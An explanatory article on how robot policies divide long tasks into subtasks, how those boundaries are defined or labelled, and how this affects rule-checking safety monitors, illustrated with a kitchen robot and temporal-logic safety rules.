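# Subtask Boundaries in Robot Policies and Safety Monitoring

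## What are subtasks, subtask boundaries and safety monitors?

A subtask is a stretch of robot behaviour with a short goal, such as "grasp the bowl". Robots that do long jobs often work through a series of subtasks, and the moment when one ends and the next begins is a subtask boundary. A safety monitor is a program that checks a working robot for broken safety rules and likely failures, and reports or acts on them. Some monitors run continuously. Others run only at the boundaries, or use the name of the current subtask to pick which rule to check, so a badly placed boundary can make them miss a dangerous movement.

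### Policies, control steps and action chunks

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Today it is usually a trained neural network. At each control step, the robot receives one command, typically a target position for its joints or hand. Zhang and Deng (2026) put the usual rate at 5 to 50 steps a second in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey that compares robots with the nervous system. Beneath the policy, a motor controller running at up to 1,000 cycles a second turns each target into force. A rollout is one run of the robot from start to finish.

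Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text, and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (the camera images, the instruction and readings of the robot's own position) and $A_t$ is the actions that follow. Most VLAs use only the current observation, so they have no record of what the gripper touched ten seconds ago.

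One pass through a large VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but a robot running at 50 steps a second needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The network therefore predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future actions, and the robot executes the first $h$ of them before the policy receives a new observation. *Reflex* (2026), a paper on speeding up such policies, points out that a run of $T$ steps then needs about $T/h$ calls to the policy. With $h = 25$, a run of 2,000 steps takes 80 calls, one every half second. If someone knocks the arm in the middle of a chunk, the policy gets no information about it until the next call. Until then, only the motor controller responds, and it holds the commanded positions, which Zhang and Deng note may be the wrong response.

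### Subtasks as options

Temporal abstraction means treating a stretch of many control steps as one unit of behaviour and choosing it as a whole. The standard formal model comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who called such a unit an option. An option has three parts:

- a start set $I$, the states in which the robot may begin the option;
- a policy $\pi$, which selects the actions while the option runs;
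- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives for each state the probability, from 0 to 1, that the option ends there.

The robot starts an option in a state that belongs to $I$ and takes an action from $\pi$. The world moves to a new state $s$. With probability $\beta(s)$ the option ends and the robot selects another one; otherwise the robot takes the next action from $\pi$ and the test repeats. In the paper's example, "open the door", the start set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is that the door is open. A single action is an option that lasts one step, so the paper's planning equations can treat single actions and longer options the same way.

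An option can end without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues also describe a mobile robot whose docking option ends either when the robot has docked with its charger or when the charger drops out of sight. They allow options to time out too. Because a timeout depends on how long the option has been running, they let $\beta$ use everything that has happened since the option began, but nothing from before it. This history is enough for a timeout, but excluding earlier events makes it harder to apply any safety rule whose cause lies in an earlier subtask.

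In a robot with two levels, a high-level policy chooses the next subtask and a low-level policy produces the movements for it. Other names for a subtask include "subgoal", "skill" and "option" (Stanford CS 224R lecture slides, *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*). A subtask usually lasts for many action chunks. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) built a simulated tabletop robot in which a large VLM, GPT-6 Astra, picks the subtask and a VLA carries it out in chunks of 16 steps. An average run took 24.62 chunks but only 3.63 calls to the large model.

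The termination condition can be a separate part of the program, but it doesn't have to be. In Chen and colleagues' system, a small trained model checks after every chunk whether the subtask is finished. In *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026), a robot model with two levels, the high-level policy instead writes out the current subtask each time it runs, and the robot has crossed a boundary if the subtask differs from the previous one.

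### A kitchen example

For example, a kitchen robot might run for 40 seconds at 50 control steps per second, for a total of 2,000 steps. Kadam and Parsa list the same control rate for the VLAs $\pi_0$ and Gemini Robotics. The robot has four subtasks, which for simplicity last 10 seconds each.

| Subtask | Time | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the raw chicken | 0–10 s | 0–499 |
| Place the chicken in the pan | 10–20 s | 500–999 |
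| Grasp a clean bowl | 20–30 s | 1,000–1,499 |
| Set the bowl down | 30–40 s | 1,500–1,999 |

The boundaries fall at steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The pan stands on a cold burner, and the burner beside it is lit. Three safety rules apply:

- **R1.** The gripper never enters the zone above a lit burner.
- **R2.** After touching raw chicken, the gripper touches nothing clean until it has been through a wash.
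- **R3.** While placing the chicken, the robot lets go of it only inside the pan.

R1 applies at every step. R2 spans subtasks, because the first two involve the chicken and the third involves the bowl. R3 applies only during the second subtask. If the robot loses its grip during the first subtask and the chicken drops back onto the cutting board, the robot can try again.

The list of subtasks contains no washing. A robot that carries out all four exactly as planned will break R2.

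### Predicates, traces and temporal operators

For a program to check these rules, someone has to write them in terms of predicates, yes-or-no statements about the current state. Seven are enough here:

- `hot`: the gripper is in the zone above a lit burner
- `raw`: the gripper is touching raw chicken
- `clean`: the gripper is touching something clean
- `washed`: a wash of the gripper finishes at this step
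- `held`: the gripper is holding the chicken
- `in_pan`: the chicken is inside the pan
- `placing`: the current subtask is "place the chicken in the pan"

Six of these describe the kitchen and the gripper. The value of `placing` comes from the robot's own software.

A trace is the record of which predicates were true at each step of a rollout. Part of one possible trace looks like this.

| Step | What happens | True predicates |
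|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | none |
| 400 | The gripper closes on the chicken | `raw`, `held` |
| 900 | Last step of the hold | `raw`, `held`, `in_pan`, `placing` |
| 901 | The gripper is open | `in_pan`, `placing` |
| 1,350 | The gripper touches the bowl | `clean`, `in_pan` |
| 1,999 | The run ends, with the bowl on the table | `in_pan` |

Even a simple predicate takes some engineering. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks simulated robots against safety rules, counts an object as held when at least two parts of the gripper's fingers touch it and the fingers have closed far enough. It ignores changes shorter than five steps. It reads contacts and positions directly from the simulator, but a robot in a real kitchen has to estimate them from cameras and touch sensors, and an error in a predicate can make the verdict wrong.

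Rules about traces need a language that can express order in time. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) adds four temporal operators to the ordinary "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$). De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the exact meanings. For statements $p$ and $q$ and a step $i$ of the trace:

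- **Next**, $\mathbf{X}\,p$: step $i$ has a successor, and $p$ is true there.
- **Until**, $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$: $q$ is true at step $i$ or some later step $j$, and $p$ is true at every step from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$.
- **Eventually**, $\mathbf{F}\,p$: $p$ is true at step $i$ or at some later step of the trace.
- **Always**, $\mathbf{G}\,p$: $p$ is true at step $i$ and at every later step of the trace.

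R1 is the easiest to write:

$$\text{R1} = \mathbf{G}\,\neg\texttt{hot}$$

R2 needs the weak until, $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$, because the ordinary "until" would require a robot that touches raw chicken to wash at some point before the run ends. A robot that put the chicken in the pan and then stopped would break the rule without having contaminated anything. The weak until removes that requirement. It means $(p\,\mathbf{U}\,q) \lor \mathbf{G}\,p$, so either $q$ becomes true and $p$ holds until then, or $p$ holds to the end.

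$$\text{R2} = \mathbf{G}\,(\texttt{raw} \rightarrow (\neg\texttt{clean}\;\mathbf{W}\;\texttt{washed}))$$

Huang and colleagues use the weak form in their own contamination rule for this reason.

R3 concerns a release, which is a change between two steps: the gripper holds the chicken now and does not at the next step.

$$\text{R3} = \mathbf{G}\,((\texttt{placing} \land \texttt{held} \land \mathbf{X}\,\neg\texttt{held}) \rightarrow \texttt{in\_pan})$$

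The last step of a trace has no next step. *LeanLTL* (2025), which puts several temporal logics into one formal framework, distinguishes "strong next", which is false at the last step, from "weak next", which is true there. R3 needs strong next, the version defined above, because under weak next a run that stopped with the chicken still in the gripper, short of the pan, would count as a release in the wrong place.

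The trace in the table satisfies R1, provided `hot` is also false at the steps the table omits. It satisfies R3 because the chicken is inside the pan at step 900, just before the release. It breaks R2 at step 1,350, nine seconds after the gripper last touched the chicken.

### Safety violations and task failures

That run is a success by the usual measure, because the chicken is in the pan and the bowl is on the table. A safety violation (a trace that breaks a safety rule) and a task failure (a run that does not reach its goal) can each happen without the other.

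They also differ in when the verdict becomes final. Once the gripper has touched the bowl at step 1,350, nothing the robot does later can make the trace satisfy R2. By contrast, the goal "eventually the bowl is on the table" may still come true at any step until the run ends.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured task success and safety separately on 200 simulated household tasks. They trained four VLAs on successful, safe demonstrations, but 6 to 21% of successful rollouts still broke a safety rule, depending on the policy. Two of the policies completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0 and 31.8%, yet one broke rules in 23.8% of its rollouts and the other in 17.5%.

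A robot can also score high on safety by doing very little. The VLAs that Peng and colleagues tested without this training were safe in 78 to 83% of rollouts but finished fewer than 2% of the tasks. In many of the rollouts counted as safe, the robot never touched an object relevant to the task. Among the rollouts in which it did touch one, 30 to 54% broke a rule. A kitchen robot that stands still for 40 seconds satisfies R1, R2 and R3, so a safety rate should be reported with a measure of how much the robot did.

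*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, defines safety more broadly. Its definition covers physical harm, hazardous instructions, failures that leave a task beyond recovery, and what it calls procedural safety, which concerns the order of steps and the conditions each one needs. Under this definition, R1 is a physical safety rule and R2 is a procedural one. The broader definition is reasonable because some failed tasks do lasting damage. But a monitor can check only what someone has turned into a rule, so such damage needs its own rule.

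### Monitors that report and monitors that intervene

A monitor reads the trace as the robot produces it. It can run a check at every control step (a step check) or only when a subtask ends (a boundary check). In the kitchen example, that means 2,000 step checks or four boundary checks. For rules such as R2, the monitor must also store information from earlier steps, usually as the current state of a monitor automaton, a small finite-state machine compiled from the rule.

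How a monitor should respond to a violation depends on its purpose. The monitor in *ManiGuard* makes step checks and only reports violations. The robot carries on after breaking a rule, so the researchers can score safety and task success independently. This is the right design for a test, but it offers no protection in a kitchen, where a monitor should intervene by stopping the arm, slowing it down or preventing the next subtask from starting. A monitor that intervenes also has to act earlier. By the time `hot` is true, the gripper is already above the flame, so the monitor must react while the gripper is still on its way to prevent a breach of R1.

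### Why the boundaries matter

If a monitor makes only boundary checks, the subtask boundaries determine when it can detect a hazard. Suppose the gripper crosses the lit burner at step 700, on its way to the pan, and leaves the zone a third of a second later. Checks at steps 500 and 1,000 would miss the crossing because the gripper is somewhere harmless at both times.

Boundaries can also determine which rule applies. R3 applies only while `placing` is true. If the robot's software wrongly marks the chicken as placed at step 850, while the gripper is still short of the pan, and the chicken falls at step 860, the trace breaks no rule.

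Subtask boundaries can also determine what a monitor keeps from the past. In Chen and colleagues' system, a small model judges progress by comparing the current scene with an image from the start of the subtask, and the system replaces that image whenever it issues a new instruction. This is sensible for judging progress, because each attempt should be measured from its own starting point. But a safety monitor that cleared its records in the same way at step 1,000 would lose the record of contact with raw chicken 350 steps before the gripper reached the bowl. A longer record would still depend on boundaries. The large model in the system plans from a list of completed subtasks, and one false report of completion corrupts the list for every later call. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

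## How do robot policies divide a long task in time?

A robot usually works on four time scales at once: motor control, the action chunk, the subtask and the whole task. The rates differ widely between robots. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a stack of three networks. The lowest sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. The middle one turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions 200 times a second. The slowest is a vision-language model that sets goals such as "carry the bowls to the counter". In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 actions, about one every four seconds. The announcement gives no success rate.

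Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) report slower control and longer subtasks in *$\tau_0$-VLA*. Their four longest household tasks each have 13 to 25 subtasks and take 3 to 10 minutes.

| Level | Kitchen robot | Helix 02 | $\tau_0$-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | up to 1,000 cycles a second | 1,000 cycles a second | not given |
| Control steps | 50 a second | 200 a second | about 30 a second |
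| Action chunk | 25 steps, 0.5 s | not given | 30 steps, about 1 s |
| Subtask | 10 s | about 4 s on average | 14–27 s on average |
| Whole task | 40 s | 4 min | 3–10 min |

How often a level runs is separate from how long its units last. The high-level policy in $\tau_0$-VLA writes out the current subtask about once a second, so it usually repeats the previous one. The low-level policy runs in a separate process and reads the latest subtask from a shared store. If the high-level policy is slow or fails, the robot carries on with the old subtask. A kitchen robot built this way could still be following "place the chicken in the pan" a second after the chicken landed there. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, note that slow planning and fast correction can coexist if their outputs stay consistent, but in this example the outputs would be inconsistent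 for that second.

### Options as a semi-Markov decision process

The Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the robot is in a state $s$ and takes an action. The state and action determine the probability of each next state and the expected reward. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

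An option lasts for a number of steps $k$ that nobody knows in advance. A decision process whose choices take varying amounts of time is called semi-Markov. Sutton and colleagues proved that a Markov decision process with any fixed set of options becomes a semi-Markov one if the robot runs every option to its end. The proof relies on each option basing its decisions only on what has happened since it began. The starting state and the choice of option therefore determine the probabilities of where the option ends, how long it takes and how much reward it collects, which are all the high-level policy needs.

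If the robot starts option $o$ in state $s$ and then follows the high-level policy $\mu$, the value of that choice is

$$Q_\mu(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}+\gamma^{k}\,V_\mu(s_{t+k})\right]$$

The first $k$ terms are the rewards collected during the option. The last term is the value of the state where the option ends, discounted over the option's full duration. With $k=1$, this is the ordinary equation for a single action.

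Suppose a robot is told to "place the chicken in the pan," and we count time in steps of a few seconds each. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, each step gives a reward of $-1$, and the state with the chicken in the pan has a value of 10. The robot needs two steps in half of its attempts and four in the other half.

- Two steps: $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.20$
- Four steps: $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 + 0.6561 \times 10 = 3.12$

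The value of the option is the average of the two, 4.66. Using the average duration of three steps would give 4.58, which is slightly too low, so the high-level policy needs the probabilities of the different durations, not just their mean.

The same numbers show why a penalty in the reward is a poor substitute for a safety rule. Suppose a designer tries to enforce R1, the rule against entering the zone above a lit burner, by subtracting 3 from the reward at any step where the gripper enters that zone. A direct route takes two steps and crosses the burner in the second, so it is worth $6.20 - 0.9 \times 3 = 3.50$. A detour that always takes four steps is worth 3.12, so the high-level policy picks the direct route. A penalty of 3.5 would reverse the choice, but a longer detour would need a larger penalty.

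The high-level policy also receives only the crossing's total reward, duration and final state. Sutton and colleagues thought it too restrictive to treat options as units that cannot be examined or interrupted. They showed that a robot can do better if it compares the value of continuing with the value of changing to another option at every step, and switches whenever switching is worth more. The formal model therefore allows a robot to stop a subtask partway through.

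Larger units make planning faster. In a simulated grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave a planner options for walking to a doorway. With the goal in a doorway, two passes of the planning algorithm gave every cell an accurate value, whereas planning with single moves extended the accurate region by only one cell per pass. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it. The kitchen robot has a similar gap, because none of its four subtasks washes the gripper.

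Options also make a robot harder for an outside observer to interpret. Picking up an object and putting it down can require different actions in the same state, so a monitor that has only the current camera image may be unable to tell which subtask the robot is doing. Whether the monitor can find out depends on how the robot's designers implemented the division into subtasks.

### Skill libraries and planners

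In the oldest approach still in wide use, engineers supply a library of skills and a planner puts them in order. Today the planner is often a large language model that calls each skill as a software tool. *ChunkAct* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no robot-specific training, completed a pick-and-place task on a real arm in 19 of 20 trials. Each skill runs to completion and returns a result, and the planner rereads the whole record before making the next call.

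A boundary here occurs when a tool call returns. A monitor with access to the log gets the skill's name, settings and result, which is more than most other designs offer. But it has to separate the calls that move the robot from those that don't. In Harness VLA, an earlier system that Xu and colleagues analysed, only 20.5% of the calls moved the robot. Most of the others were for looking at the scene or reading stored instructions.

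Harness VLA made an average of 24.2 of these calls per task, which would cost about $22 with GPT-6 Astra. ChunkAct reduces the number of calls by joining the skills for a subtask into one program, which the planner starts with a single call. The program moves on to the next subtask by itself and returns control early only if something fails. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks with altered instructions and object positions, this cut the average to 8.3 calls per task and raised success from 78.8% to 83.8%.

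Calling the planner less often removes boundaries from its log. If every skill in the kitchen run succeeded, the log might contain only one call at the start and no record of the move from the chicken to the bowl. The boundaries still exist inside the program, which checks each stage before starting the next and returns an error code that identifies any failed stage, so a monitor for such a robot should read the program's record.

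### Skills learned from reward

A designer can fix the number of options and train them instead of writing the skills by hand. Training adjusts the options' policies, their termination conditions and the high-level policy together to increase the total reward.

Reward alone gives no reason to prefer a useful division because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, single actions can ultimately achieve as much as options can. Two degenerate solutions can therefore earn as much reward as any sensible one. In one, every option ends after a single step, so the high-level policy makes all the decisions and the kitchen run would have a boundary at each of its 2,000 steps. In the other, one option runs for the whole episode, so the high-level policy makes a single choice and the kitchen run would have no boundary before the end. Similarly, according to Stanford CS 224R, training both levels together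 with a learned code as the link between them produces a flat policy, one with no real division into levels.

A designer can discourage very short options by adding a small penalty for each switch, or can fix their length in advance. The boundaries then depend partly on the size of the penalty or the chosen length.

In this approach, a boundary is the step at which the learned termination condition ends an option. If the software exposes that event, a monitor can log its time and the option's number. But "option 3" has no agreed meaning, so someone would have to study many runs to find out whether it corresponds to grasping, and further training could change what it corresponds to. R3 applies only while the robot is placing the chicken, so a monitor could not use option numbers to apply it until someone had worked out which options correspond to placing.

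### Goal states and goal images

A high-level policy can also specify the next state to reach, such as a position of the gripper relative to the bowl. The low-level policy earns reward for reaching that state. Other systems use a picture as the goal. The Stanford lecture describes one in which a high-level image-editing model draws the scene as it should look after the next step, and a low-level policy tries to produce that scene. The image-editing model can learn from ordinary video of people, without subtask labels.

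$\pi_{0.7}$, a robot model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, takes written subtasks along with goal images that a small second model generates during the run, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

The boundary is the moment when a new goal replaces the old one. If the goal is a set of coordinates, a monitor can easily measure the robot's distance from it and can reject a goal above the lit burner before the arm moves. If the goal is an image, the monitor needs another model to interpret it, which adds a source of error. Both kinds of goal specify only where the subtask should end, so a robot given a picture of the chicken in the pan could still take a path over the flame.

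### Language subtasks in one network or two

Many VLAs receive their subtasks as text. The 2026 Stanford lecture distinguishes two designs. In one, a single network writes the subtask and then produces the actions, as in $\pi_{0.5}$ from Physical Intelligence. In the other, one network writes the subtask and a second carries it out, as a VLM and a VLA do in the earlier system Hi Robot. A single large network may be too slow for control at 50 steps a second. The lecture found no conclusive comparison of the two designs.

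Google DeepMind uses two networks, a planning model and a VLA. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the planning model gives the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the tasks of its successor, released in July 2026, as lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers register a VLA as a tool, which the planning model calls. An outside monitor could therefore log each instruction as a tool call. The planning model can also work out the next step while the robot is still moving, so it may write an instruction some time before the robot starts to carry it out.

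A boundary in these systems is a change of subtask in the text. The text is readable, but comparing it word for word would produce false boundaries, because "grasp the bowl" and "pick up the bowl" are the same subtask. When Cai and colleagues scored their high-level policy, exact matching would have marked many correct answers as wrong, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two descriptions meant the same immediate action. A monitor that takes the value of `placing` from text needs a similar step, unless the robot's designers make the high-level policy choose from a fixed list.

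The networks in a robot policy do not always communicate in words. In Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, a VLM with 7 billion parameters runs 7 to 9 times a second and passes a list of numbers (a latent vector) to a much smaller network that controls the upper body. Figure trained the two networks together, and nothing in that training requires the vector to change where a person would place a boundary. A monitor could record the vector and still be unable to identify what the robot was about to do. Helix does output one readable signal along with its movements, an estimate of how much of the current behaviour is complete. The system uses this estimate to end one behaviour before starting another.

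Helix 02 also uses latent goals. The next version, Helix 2.5, appeared in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure tested Helix 2.5 on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data, and that 56% of the trials succeeded. Figure counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in for safety.

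### Search and written memory in $\tau_0$-VLA

In $\tau_0$-VLA, the high-level policy sends subtasks to the low-level policy as text and also keeps a written memory of what the robot has done. Each time the high-level policy runs, it receives the task, the latest images, the previous subtask and this memory. It then updates the memory and proposes a subtask. If it assigned high enough probabilities to the words it generated, the proposal goes directly to the low-level policy.

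Otherwise the system searches by sampling several possible subtasks, and an image model predicts how the scene would look after each one. A third model scores the predicted results. The system keeps the best candidates, extends them with further subtasks and scores the longer plans in the same way. A final model uses the remaining plans to write the next subtask, which may not appear in any of them.

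Cai and colleagues first tested how much subtasks help without this search. They used the same low-level policy in both conditions and ran ten trials of each task on a real robot.

| Task | Successes with the whole instruction | Successes with subtasks and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 0/10 | 4/10 |
| Make milk tea | 5/10 | 5/10 |

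The search then raised success from 5 to 7 out of 10 on cleaning a room and making milk tea, and from 6 to 9 on sorting books. With ten trials per task, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance. The cooking result is more convincing because the researchers identified the cause. Adding salt hardly changes how the food looks, so a policy working from the current image tended to add it twice or leave it out. The memory records whether the robot has already added it.

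Raw chicken presents the same problem, since a gripper that has touched it can look clean. The memory in $\tau_0$-VLA could record the contact in readable text, but the high-level policy writes that memory and can make mistakes. The researchers trained the policy on memories that lagged behind the real state or ran ahead of it, so that it would learn to correct such errors. A monitor for R2 should still keep its own record, because otherwise a mistake in the robot's memory would also make the check fail.

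### Flat policies and action chunks

A flat policy receives the instruction for the whole task and produces one action chunk after another, with no explicit subtasks. In the kitchen run, a chunk could end with the gripper halfway to the pan. A monitor can log when each chunk starts, but it must infer the subtask from the state of the kitchen, for example from the step at which `held` becomes true.

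Flat policies, which turn instructions directly into actions, do poorly when a task differs from their training. Xu and colleagues list eight such VLAs with success rates of 0 to 50% on LIBERO-Pro, compared with 78.8% for Harness VLA. The systems use different models and training, so the gap does not measure the benefit of planning alone.

A robot's policy can also look flat from outside when it is not. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a test service in which developers adapt the company's models and run them on its servers. If the server returns only actions, a monitor on a robot using this service cannot see any subtasks the model generates.

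| Approach | What counts as a boundary | What an outside monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Skill library and planner | A tool call returns | The skill's name, settings and result |
| Options learned from reward | The termination condition ends an option | The time and an option number with no fixed meaning |
| Goal states or images | A new goal replaces the old one | The goal, though images need interpretation |
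| VLA with language subtasks | The subtask in the text changes | The subtask in words |
| VLA with a latent link | The model estimates that a behaviour is complete | The estimate, if the software exposes it |
| Flat policy | None, only the ends of chunks | The timing of chunks |

### A common control loop

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study from June 2026, fitted many of the systems with two levels into one control loop based on options:

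1. The system takes a camera image and, in some versions, adds a description in words.
2. It updates its memory.
3. The VLM reads the task and the memory and writes an instruction.
4. The VLA produces an action from the current image and the instruction, and the robot executes it. This step repeats until the termination condition is true.
5. The system returns to step 1.

The termination condition can depend on the image, the time or both. The study's standard setting was a timer of 8 seconds, or 400 control steps. With that timer, the VLM on the kitchen robot would run at steps 0, 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600, none of which matches a boundary between the robot's four subtasks. At step 800, the robot is carrying the chicken and its instruction should stay the same. A monitor that treated every call to the VLM as a boundary would check at the wrong times.

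In this loop, only the termination condition can end the current instruction between calls to the VLM. A safety check that has to act during a subtask must therefore be part of that condition or act directly on the VLA's commands.

Hu and colleagues compared three systems that used the same VLA. The flat system had no VLM. The naive hierarchy had a VLM that received raw images and had no extended reasoning or memory, and it ended each instruction on a fixed timer. The best hierarchy had a VLM with extended reasoning, descriptions of which objects were touching, and lessons from earlier runs, and it used a detector to end each instruction when the robot had completed it. The main tests used a simulated two-armed robot, and each simulation figure is an average over five tasks with 200 trials per task.

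| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 fruits |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 fruits |

On short tasks, adding a VLM in the naive way made no difference. On long tasks it added 15 percentage points, and the better design added another 27. Part of that second gain depended on the simulator reporting exactly which objects were in contact, information a real robot would not have. In a real-robot test with only five trials, the best system worked from images alone and still placed the most fruits on the right plates. A second simulated benchmark, with different models, gave the same ranking, with the flat policy at 43.3%, the naive hierarchy at 70.0% and the best hierarchy at 83.8%.

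Success on long tasks depended heavily on how well the low-level policy followed instructions. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLA on demonstrations from the test environment, its success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to the model following newly worded instructions less well. In the second benchmark, they fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on a single instruction, and success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. The text of a subtask is therefore evidence of what the VLM requested, but the arm may be doing something else, so a monitor should check the subtask's name against the robot's actual movements and contacts.

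Memory made less difference than it did for $\tau_0$-VLA. Success on long tasks stayed between 57.8 and 59.9% whether the VLM received one previous step or the whole run. This is probably because the tasks took place on a table in full view, where the current image shows which objects the robot has already moved. An image would not show whether the robot had already salted a pan or touched raw chicken with its gripper.

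Hu and colleagues measured task success, so their results do not show whether the better systems were also safer. They used static scenes and assumed that delays did not matter. Neither condition would hold in a kitchen where a person might reach across the counter during an 8-second instruction.

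## How are subtask boundaries found in recorded demonstrations?

Robots learn many of their skills from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. A recording usually comes with one instruction for the whole task and no marks between subtasks, so training a policy on subtasks requires adding the boundaries. Developers now do this on a large scale. The training data for *PDRVLA* (2026), a VLA, includes subtask labels for about 1.88 million recordings, or 20,101 hours.

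These labels affect safety checks in two ways. A policy trained on them will tend to change subtask where the labels change. R3 lets the robot release the chicken only inside the pan while placing it, so anyone who checks the recordings against R3 has to take the value of `placing` from the labels.

### Marks from the operator

People can mark subtask boundaries during or after recording. For the real-robot tests in *CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the operator pressed a key at each boundary while steering the arm. For marking boundaries afterwards, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, offers a tool that assigns a range of video frames to each subtask.

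With *SuperSuit* (2026), a wearable frame for recording demonstrations, the operator describes each subtask aloud, which leaves their hands free. People often describe an action shortly before or after doing it, so a program also looks for physical changes such as pauses and grasps. A language model uses the speech and the physical changes to propose boundaries, and a person corrects them. This took 15 seconds of human work per recording, compared with 37 seconds for marking everything by hand.

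### Changes in the gripper, the motion and the forces

Recordings also contain the robot's own sensor readings. The gripper's are the easiest to use, because closing the gripper usually starts a hold and opening it ends one. *SPARC* (2026), a labelling method, uses the gripper signal to find each cycle of approach, contact and release. A language model then matches the cycles to the instruction to name the objects. The kitchen run would give two cycles, one for the chicken and one for the bowl. The method would find no cycles in a recording of a robot wiping a table with a cloth already in hand, because the gripper stays closed throughout.

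Change-point detection looks for steps at which the statistics of a signal change. *PRIMT* (2025), a method for training robots from preferences, uses an algorithm called PELT, which chooses the number of cuts $M$ and their positions $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ to minimise

$$\sum_{m=0}^{M} C(x_{\tau_m:\tau_{m+1}}) + \beta_M$$

Here $C$ measures how much the signal $x$ varies within a segment, typically as the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean, and $\beta_M$ is a penalty for making $M$ cuts. Suppose the gripper's speed over eight steps is 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10, 10. Treated as one segment, these values have a mean of 6 and $C = 8 \times 4^2 = 128$. A cut in the middle reduces the total $C$ to zero, so the algorithm makes it if the added penalty is below 128. The penalty thus helps determine the number of subtasks. Because the cuts depend on changes in speed, a pause on the way to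 the pan could produce an unwanted cut, while a steady movement across the lit burner would produce none.

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) reviews methods that cut a demonstration where the contact force changes suddenly or where the gripper comes close to an object. The paper's own method groups steps by the movement's goal and by measurements such as force and distance. It analyses all demonstrations of a task together, which makes the cuts more consistent than analysing each recording separately.

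### Jumps in visual features

Some methods need only the video. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Visual Decomposer*, use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. During a short action, the features usually get steadily closer to those of the action's final image. The method works backwards:

1. Take the last image $o_t$ as a goal.
2. Measure the distance $d(o_h;o_t)$ from each earlier image $o_h$ to the goal.
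3. Find the latest $h$ for which $d(o_h;o_t) < d(o_{h+1};o_t)$, so that the robot moved away from the goal image between $h$ and $h+1$.
4. Make $o_h$ the new goal and repeat until the recording runs out.

In practice, the researchers also smooth the distances and set a minimum gap between cuts. In the kitchen run, the method would start from the bowl on the table and ideally make its first cut near the moment the robot grasped it. But the method can use only what the network detects in the image, so it could miss contamination on the gripper.

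### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a state that many routes pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list several ways to find useful subgoals, including looking for states that lie between densely connected regions and states that the robot visits often only on successful runs. Holding the chicken is a plausible bottleneck because it connects the states where the chicken is on the board to those where it is in the pan.

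The method needs many runs or a model of the possible moves, because a single recording follows one route and can't show where other routes would meet. It would also miss the step of washing the gripper, because the robot can reach the bowl without it, even though R2 depends on that step.

### Labels from language and vision-language models

A VLM can find and name the subtasks. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) labelled about 400,000 recordings this way in *ProcVLM*. Their VLM watched the whole video and listed the subtasks, using set patterns such as "grasp" and "place". It then marked when each one started and finished, and software copied the labels to the frames.

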